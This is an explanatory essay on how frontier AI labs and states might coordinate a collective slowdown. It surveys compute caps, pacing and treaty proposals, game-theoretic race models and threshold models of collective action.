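# When States and AI Labs Would Join a Collective Slowdown: Thresholds, Signals and the Cost of Going First

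## What would be coordinated, and who would have to join?

In a collective slowdown of artificial intelligence, several AI developers or several states deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable AI systems, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. The industry calls these systems the frontier, and the few companies that build them are the frontier labs. Calls to slow down go back several years but became much more prominent in 2026, as the labs handed a growing share of AI research to AI itself. The worry is that systems that help build their successors will improve faster than people can learn to understand and control them.

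Many of those in a position to slow AI down would rather do it together than alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says this is because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Whether this willingness leads to joint action depends partly on what the parties would be agreeing to and who else would have to join.

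### What a slowdown could limit

A slowdown is any deliberate cut in the rate at which frontier capabilities advance. Most treaty proposals would do this by capping training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Calculation on that scale needs large numbers of specialised chips, which outsiders can count. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states forbid any training run above a fixed amount of compute and use monitoring mechanisms in the hardware to check on one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as an example of a first ceiling.

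AI would keep improving even if such a cap were set below what labs commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. *The Closing Window* adds restrictions on research that would make the limit obsolete. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a limit based instead on perplexity, which measures how badly a trained model predicts text it has not seen. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but that labs could game it. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

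Other proposals target automated AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a lab's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In its illustration, that share falls from 64 percent to 19, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 percent to 51. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year, which it says is most likely too little. The alternative is to restrict which models a lab's researchers may use. A lag would allow only models that are some months old, and a freeze would allow none above a set level of capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the compute cap as about equal or slightly better, and would ideally have both.

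Limits on release are the mildest of these measures. In August 2026, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought this would in effect be a slowdown. That seems only partly right, because a lab that may not release a model can still train the next one and use the unreleased model to help. Limits on release may slow rivals more, since some train their models on the outputs of a leader's released models.

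Whatever limit the parties choose, each must be able to check that the others are keeping to it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) compares six rules for a single lab. A pause that turns all compute over to customers requires proof that no chip is training or improving a model. A lag requires knowing which model the lab's own researchers are using, and a ceiling on risk requires outside assessors to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a lag would need audited accounts of how a lab uses its compute, because a lab that wanted to cheat would run the forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring.

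### Pause, pacing and treaty ban

A pause is a slowdown to zero. Pacing is the labs' word for a partial slowdown, and its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, a leading US lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed speed limits on AI that improves AI.

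Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" more broadly in *How to pace the US frontier*, to cover any measure that moderates when AIs above a given capability level arrive. Under this definition, a pause is the slowest pace. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in operation. Without a shared definition, two labs can both promise to pace, mean different things by it, and each conclude in good faith that the other has broken its word.

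A pause is easier to define, but it does not stop everything. In Gan's account, a pause removes the danger of each step to a stronger model for as long as it lasts, but the danger from using existing models continues month by month. Chips also keep accumulating. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a research path that would have taken half of a lab's compute takes only an eighth if the lab starts a year later. Because of this growth, the longer a pause runs, the faster a secret programme could reach the frontier at which others stopped. Gan (2026) discusses this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

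Under a treaty ban, unlike both of the other options, states bind themselves and then the labs on their territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the most detailed proposal here, combines control of chips with restrictions on research. Labs could still serve their existing models, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. The ban would also end differently from the other two options, since it is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of that might include years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and a consensus that the methods work. Such a condition for ending a treaty would be unusual. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement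 and found none that specified criteria for dissolving the whole treaty. They mostly set out what happens when one state wants to leave.

### The parties

Here, a party is a state or an AI lab that can join a slowdown or stay out. The most important US labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five were at the White House in September 2026 for a voluntary safety accord, along with the chip designer Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The same month, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. None of them can slow the others, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead and the work behind it without making anyone safer, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out.

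The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Finke puts the best US models about seven months ahead of China's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, gives the US a lead of four to eight months but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. Catching up can take longer than the current lead because a follower learns partly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes.

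Governments can compel labs that will not join voluntarily. They may also have to act before willing labs can coordinate, since Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Neither the US nor the Chinese government looks close to joining. Qi (2026), writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. The article also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

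The states that control the chip supply also matter. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, South Korea dominates specialised memory, and Japan supplies materials and tools. None of these states leads in frontier AI, but they can affect how fast others develop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat chip fabrication and distribution as chokepoints where a pause could take hold. Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO members and China, which would include the Netherlands but leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

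People who favour a slowdown disagree about whether China has to join from the start. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US has a large enough advantage to begin without China, because it has about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says in effect that it depends on how long the slowdown must last. If making AI safe takes many years, no American lead is long enough, and a deal with China is likely necessary. Lifland would still have the US pause first, partly to show China that it is serious.

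### The choice as a game

Game theory can describe the position of any one of these parties relative to another. Suppose each can either slow or race. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for this party and the second is for the other. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the party prefers, all things considered.

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
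| **This party slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **This party races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. This table has two. If both parties slow, one that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches to slowing drops from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are stable, and preferring the first is not enough to move either party out of the second. This is a coordination game, meaning that each player wants to do what it expects the other to do.

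What a party should do depends on its expectations. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other's slowing. Its expected payoffs are:

- from slowing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the chance that the other party slows. A party that puts this chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it should race, even though it would much prefer that both slow. Its rival may be racing for the same reason.

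If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the lone racer would gain a lasting lead, racing yields 5 rather than 4 when the other party slows, and 2 rather than 0 when it races. Racing is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other party does, so p no longer affects the decision. The only equilibrium left is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the first game, an offer to slow if the other does is sincere, and good enough assurance can lead both to slow. In the second, the party making the offer would want to break it as soon as the other slowed, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing. Researchers use formal models of the race to try to settle which game better describes AI.

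Even in the first game, racing has an advantage. A party that thinks the other is equally likely to slow or race can expect 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing. Game theorists call the equilibrium whose strategy does best under these odds risk-dominant. Here that equilibrium is mutual racing, although mutual slowing yields twice as much.

The table also shows how one party's joining affects the other's willingness to join. Slowing is worse than racing by 2 if the other party races, but better by 1 if it slows. Joining is therefore a strategic complement, meaning that each party becomes more willing to join as others do. If R is the reward from racing alone and p is the probability that the other party slows, the advantage of slowing over racing is (6 − R)p − 2. When R is below 4, the parties are in a coordination game, and each needs to believe that the other will slow with probability at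 least 2/(6 − R). When R is between 4 and 6, the other's joining still makes slowing more attractive, but never better than racing. When R is above 6, joining is a strategic substitute, so each party that slows gives the next a stronger reason to race.

A party in this position has to judge separately how great the danger is, what the others will do, and how much it would lose by being wrong. The danger affects its decision through the payoffs. If the party believes that its own racing is dangerous even when it races alone, R falls. At R = 2, the probability it must assign to the others slowing drops from two-thirds to a half. But the danger from a rival that races regardless affects the party whether it slows or not. That danger lowers the payoffs of 0 and 2 by the same amount and leaves the threshold unchanged, so a lab can be very frightened of AI and still have no reason to slow down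 first.

The variable p represents what the others will do, and two parties that agree completely about the danger can still estimate it differently. Lifland's proposed American pause is partly an attempt to raise China's estimate of p. The experts in Global Times suggest how such a signal could fail.

A party that misjudges its rival loses 2 if it slows while the rival races, and 1 if it races when the rival would have slowed. The two-thirds threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. If a party could quickly find out that its rival was still racing, and resume before losing much, the first loss might fall from 2 to a half. It would then need to see only a one-in-three chance that the rival will slow.

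## Would each party stop if the others did?

One party's decision to slow can lead the next to slow only if each would rather slow than race once enough others have slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would rather race no matter how many others slow. Formal models of the AI race differ on whether the parties face this dilemma.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*, which models competing teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster was more likely when the teams were hostile and when they knew a lot about each other's progress. In this model a catastrophe is at worst as bad as losing to an enemy, while some recent models allow it to be far worse. The models also differ in whether one party's stopping makes anyone safer.

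### When a lead is worth more than the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research institute RAND, models two identical countries racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. One country is certain to reach AGI first, and it receives A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risks of misuse, war and loss of control.

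Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, whatever the other does. The value of this to the country, written here as g, is:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the rival is accelerating, the country incurs c whatever it does, so it does better by accelerating too. If the rival is holding back, the country gains g by accelerating but also incurs c. Acceleration is therefore dominant when g > c, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When g < c, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

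Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a country that holds back alone has a 20 percent chance of winning. Then g is 30. If c is 20, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If c is 120, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p gains pc − g on average by holding back itself, so it needs p to be at least g/c, which is 25 percent when c is 120. In this game, the greater the danger, the less confident each country needs to be that the other will hold back.

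This argument depends heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to create the full danger. If a second one added to the danger, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge it might, a country would have some reason to hold back even if its rival kept racing.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and if a country earns more in the meantime from shared restraint than from accelerating alone. The second condition looks doubtful for companies, because better models win them customers long before AGI. If each country can detect cheating, the threat of permanent acceleration in response can also deter it.

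The outlook for repeated play is worse in a second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). A single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated play intensifies the rivalry, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

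### A catastrophe that strikes both sides

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which is that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter the race. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The one that goes first pays a cost I. With probability π its AGI is safe and it wins a prize V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

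- from leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- from following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever V > I/π, however large D is. But leading has a positive payoff only when V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger D raises only the upper limit, so the region widens as the danger grows.

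The numbers from the RAND example can be reused here. Let V be 125 and π be 0.8, so the expected prize is again 100, and let deployment cost 10. The expected cost is then 20 if D is 100, and 120 if D is 600.

| | Expected cost of catastrophe: 20 | Expected cost of catastrophe: 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues: gain from accelerating if the rival holds back | 10 | −90 |
| Abraham and colleagues: gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | 30 | 30 |
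| Tan: payoff from leading | 70 | −30 |
| Tan: payoff from following | −20 | −120 |
| Tan: gain from leading rather than following | 90 | 90 |

The greater danger turns the RAND game from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but it doesn't affect the choice in Tan's. The two models give the same result when a rival is certain to accelerate. In that case, the danger doesn't affect the choice in the RAND game either, and the gain from accelerating is 30 in both columns.

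Tan's follower always faces a rival that deploys, and the payoffs include no outcome in which neither player deploys. Suppose there were one, worth 0 to each player. A player sure that its rival would wait would then deploy if the payoff from leading were 70 and wait if it were −30. With this outcome, the suicide region becomes a coordination game, in which each player does what it expects the other to do.

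Tan attributes the difference to timing, arguing that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas each side in a race already under way assumes the other will accelerate. Tan accepts that a leader would become cautious again if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. That caution might not last, because a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system of its own. But the case against a pause then depends on what the rival will do, which is what an agreement tries to change.

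The same reasoning leads Tan to doubt the value of warning shots, limited AI disasters that alert the world to the risk of a larger one. A warning shot raises both players' estimates of D, which cancels out. It could even speed up the race, because a player that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference in safety. Tan calls this the saviour premium and sees the reasoning behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If D is 600 and the player gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, the premium is 60. This is six times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. In the RAND game, by contrast, a warning shot that raised c would reduce the assurance each country needs.

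Tan would change the payoffs instead, either by making the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or by sharing the prize. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region entirely, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much. If the prize were shared, the loser would need a guaranteed 48 percent of it, given the numbers above and a D of 600.

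### Leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states could have a selfish interest in a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. In the paper's model, two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Racing improves the odds of winning. In the paper's main illustration, a state level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while the rival pauses.

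A state prefers to pause, given that the other does, when:

(1 + C)/W ≥ q(1 − e^(−k))/(1 − s)

The left side is how many times worse a catastrophe is than losing, with both measured from a safe win. On the right, q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, s is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner's AI is safe, and k measures the speed gained by racing (1.5 in the main illustration). Between level rivals, the right side is about 2.6. For a state to pause even while the other races, a catastrophe has to be about 9.9 times as bad as losing. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four strategic worlds:

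- **Preemption:** both states race. Level rivals are here when a catastrophe is less than 2.6 times as bad as losing.
- **Trust:** each state pauses only if it expects the other to. For level rivals this is the range from 2.6 to 9.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, and neither needs any assurance. Level rivals reach this above 9.9.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races. This requires a large gap. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time on equal terms, it pauses regardless of its rival once a catastrophe is 2.4 times as bad as losing, but the laggard joins only at 4.6.

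Mutual expectations matter most when the rivals are close. With an 88 percent leader there is no Trust world, because the leader pauses on its own before the laggard is willing to join. Uncertainty about what it takes to win also makes a slowdown easier, since extra speed then adds less to a party's chance of winning. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the figure of 2.6 for level rivals to about 1.8.

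The model generously assumes that during a pause both states keep working towards superintelligence, and that one eventually wins with a perfectly safe AI. A real pause that only postponed the danger would be worth less. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. Their evidence is mainly opinion polls, experts' statements and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025, which show more concern but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

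### Labs competing for a prize

Companies may weigh these things differently from states. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three hypothetical labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Every lab that survives has a business worth 1 unit, and the winner of the commercial contest gets 3 more. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing.

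Slowing down gives safety research more time. Let m be the reduction in accumulated danger from one more month of delay. A racing lab accepts the delay only if:

m ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)h

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and h is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A rule setting the same research share for every lab would need only m ≥ r, because no lab would gain a lead on the others.

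In Gan's calibration, a racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. Of the 8.3 points, about 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the harm its speed does to the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates the programming side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

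Removing only the contest would cut it to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs already took full account of the harm their research did to others, removing the contest would close only the last 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75. None of these figures comes from measurements of real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then assumed that racing labs would spend half of their compute on research and set the strength of the contest, the 7.5 points, to match.

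With these numbers, a lab would not keep to the common rule even if the other two did. If it broke away at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 to about 39 percent. But it would finish 51 months ahead and have a 96 percent chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would rise from about 1.6 units to 2.2. This prisoner's dilemma arises largely because the lab counts only the loss of its own business in a catastrophe. If its leaders also counted a loss of about 2 units for the harm to everyone else, roughly the value of an average lab, breaking away at full speed would no longer raise its expected payoff, though a smaller breach might.

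If a single lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. With three labs, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that every lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that business, so the calibration gives no reason to expect that a small first step would lead others to slow down.

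### What divides the models

The table compares the models on the two assumptions that matter most. It measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than a safe win, and how much worse losing would be.

| Model | How much worse is a catastrophe than losing? | Does stopping alone lower the risk? | Would a party stop if the others did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No fixed limit | No, one racer brings the full cost | Yes, if c > g |
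| Tan | No fixed limit | No, the rival deploys anyway | The payoffs leave this case out |
| Roussel and colleagues | No fixed limit | A little, from 15 to 12 percent | Yes, above 2.6 times for level rivals |
| Gan | 1.3 times | Yes, from 75 to 57 percent | No, at the calibrated values |

Whether any assurance about its rivals could persuade a party to stop depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Gan's labs rate a catastrophe as only a third worse than losing, and they don't hold back even when they are certain that the others will stay slow. A party also needs more assurance if stopping alone would not lower the risk, because it then has no reason to go first.

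Some parties may not want a joint slowdown. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each get 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely, which game theorists call Deadlock. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the greatest risk a player can build up over the race exceeds about 13 percent. Players who believed the risk was lower would turn down a slowdown even if everyone were certain to comply.

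### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the race is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma. If rivals hold back, a lab or state that accelerates may capture the whole market or a decisive strategic lead. If they accelerate, holding back means falling behind permanently. Dasdan also judges AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in most respects, partly because its military and economic uses are inseparable. But he presents his claim that accelerating is the dominant strategy as an argument rather than a proof, and notes that the RAND game is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of its range. The argument is weakest when rivals hold back, because a party that accelerates alone creates a danger that would otherwise not exist, so the size of the winnings isn't enough to show that accelerating is the better choice.

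The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* bases its reply on that danger. The payoff is zero if nobody builds superintelligence. A party that builds it alone gains V if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't, so it does better to refrain when it puts the chance of losing control above V/(V + D). The post is partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. Ash would be right if doom were only as bad as winning is good, but if doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

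This crossover is the upper limit of Tan's suicide region, rearranged and without the cost of deployment. The post describes the game above it as a stag hunt, another name for this kind of coordination game. So the same payoffs support Tan's pessimism if the rival is sure to go ahead, and the post's optimism if the rival can be persuaded to stop.

The crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a party cannot lose to rivals that have really stopped. Under a complete pause, the fear of losing matters only when a party doubts that its rivals have stopped. In the models of Abraham and Roussel and their colleagues, that fear also affects the temptation to cheat, because even the cautious option is a slower race that somebody wins. A party that dreads losing much more than it wants to win might therefore keep to a complete pause but break an agreement on pacing.

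One reader of the post objected that winning might be worth far more than the post assumes. The winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, and superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A larger V raises the crossover and could restore the prisoner's dilemma. The author replied that most people in government do not think about life extension when they make these decisions, but that the heads of AI labs very well might.

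The post also points out that Amodei and Musk have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If they think a catastrophe is over nine times as bad as winning is good, by their own estimates they are in a coordination game and should be willing to stop if their rivals do. A board that counted only the company's own losses, as the labs in Gan's model do, would have much less reason to agree to stop.

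## How can one party's entry bring in the next?

Even if every party would slow down once enough others had, each may require a different number. One lab might follow a single rival, while another waits for most of the industry. How many parties follow the first depends on how these thresholds are distributed, and a small gap between them can stop the process almost at once.

### A riot that spreads and one that doesn't

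*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a riot to show how one person's joining can bring in the next. Everyone in a crowd has a threshold, the number or share of others who must have joined before that person will. At this point the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to exceed the drawbacks. People with a threshold of zero, the instigators, would riot alone.

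In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the instigator, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

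The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter warns that a group's behaviour is a poor guide to what its members want. If one lab slowed down and no other followed, the rest might be unwilling to slow down, or they might all be waiting for a second lab to join.

The two-state model of Roussel and colleagues also fits this description. When one state is far ahead and a catastrophe would be much worse than losing, the leader has a threshold of zero. It pauses without waiting for the other state, and its pause is enough for the laggard to join.

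### Resting points and tipping points

For a group of any size, let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t, and let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next round, so:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, that is, when the people willing to join at the current level are exactly those who have already joined. On a graph of F against r, these points are where the curve meets the 45-degree line.

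If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, participation has three resting points, at just under 1 percent, about 14 percent and almost 100 percent. The table shows how participation changes from two starting levels if people can leave as well as join.

| Share taking part at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
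|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 20% | 31% | 72% | Almost 100% |

The middle resting point, at 14 percent, is a tipping point because F crosses the line from below there. When participation is slightly higher, more people are willing to join than have joined, so it grows, and when it is slightly lower, fewer are willing, so it shrinks. At the other two points F crosses from above, and participation returns to the same level after a small disturbance. The slope of F is roughly the number of further people each new entrant brings in, which is above one at the tipping point and below one at the stable points.

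If nobody has joined at the start, no more than 1 percent of this crowd ever joins, although its average member would join if a quarter of the others did. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just above that value, the final number jumped to nearly 100, because the lower resting point had merged with the tipping point and both had disappeared. With a wider spread, more people are willing to join early. By the same reasoning, a slowdown might start more easily in an industry split between enthusiasts and sceptics than in one where every lab is moderately willing.

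The economist Thomas Schelling was working on similar problems at about the same time. He used the term critical mass, meaning enough participants for an activity to keep itself going. His examples, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, include faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball games and applause. The same people can keep a weekly game going for years or never get one started, depending on how many turn up at first. Schelling found that an activity may have several self-sustaining levels of participation. An industry-wide slowdown could likewise be stable once it existed, yet impossible to reach if parties joined one at a time.

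### Six labs

If six labs have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first slows by itself, the second follows, and eventually all six have slowed. If the second lab's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first lab would still slow, but no others would follow.

| Labs already slowing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs willing to slow, original thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
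| Labs willing to slow, second lab's threshold raised | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Now no one joins after the first lab. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that for everyone to join, more members must be willing than have already joined at every level short of full participation. The second row meets this condition in every column, but the third row fails it in one.

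How many labs join depends on where the gap falls. Raising the fourth lab's threshold by one would stop the slowdown at three labs, while raising the sixth lab's would lose only that lab. In the stalled case, a government that compelled any one of the waiting labs to slow would bring in the other four too. The most useful lab to persuade is therefore the next in line, which may be neither the most powerful nor the most reluctant.

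### Large holdouts and selective attention

Labs differ in size, and a party may care less about how many others have slowed than about how much of the frontier they account for. The thresholds in the original example can be kept in the same order but expressed as shares of the industry, from zero to five-sixths. If the most reluctant lab has half of all compute and the other five have a tenth each, the first lab's entry brings the total to only 10 percent. The second lab needs 17 percent, so the process stops there. If the big lab is instead the instigator, with a threshold of zero, its entry brings the total to 50 percent. Three more labs then join, bringing it to 80 percent, and the last two follow in turn.

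A large holdout can also keep others from joining. If a lab with half the compute never slows down, no party that needs more than half of all compute to be covered first will join, however many small labs do. The imbalance between countries may be even greater. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times China's AI compute. If so, a slowdown by every American lab would cover 90 percent of the two countries' total, while one by every Chinese lab would cover only 10 percent.

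Parties also watch some rivals more closely than others. In Granovetter's example, someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But suppose this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts double. The rioters then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Friendships can also stop a riot. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships most often cut the number of rioters from 100 to one, because each step depended on one particular person noticing the step before it.

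A lab may watch only its nearest rival. If the two leading labs watch only each other, and each would slow once the other had, four smaller labs could slow without causing either to follow. Governments could get stuck in the same way. Beijing may watch Washington more closely than it watches any lab, and Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China.

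The parties watching also have to agree on what counts as joining. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman soon endorsed his call. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) dismissed this as an attempt to keep control of the market, pointing out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. A reader who accepted that account would not count any of the three labs as having joined.

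### Preferences that people hide

Parties may also misjudge how willing the others are. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone and then look inevitable. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even in December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, were looking for another country to take him when his permission to stay in France ran out the following April.

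In Kuran's model, people choosing a side in public weigh the reward for supporting it against the integrity they would lose through preference falsification, which means expressing a view they do not hold. The reward grows with the number of people who support that side. The more a person privately dislikes the regime, the less visible opposition it takes for them to oppose it openly. This threshold therefore depends on both the person's private preferences and the penalty for revealing them.

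Two of Kuran's illustrations start with no public opposition, so the two societies look equally calm from outside. In one, the opposition grows by itself only if people believe that more than half of the population supports it, and it then settles at 80 percent. In the other, a belief that just over 20 percent support it is enough, and everyone ends up joining. In this model, a sudden change in what people expect one another to do can start a revolution. Growing discontent can move a society from the first state towards the second, but it cannot start a revolution alone, because even the regime's bitterest opponents may find going first too risky.

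Kuran later gave the same explanation for the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* concludes from his account that a change in one person's threshold can start a bandwagon, and that a revolution may be close without even its future participants knowing.

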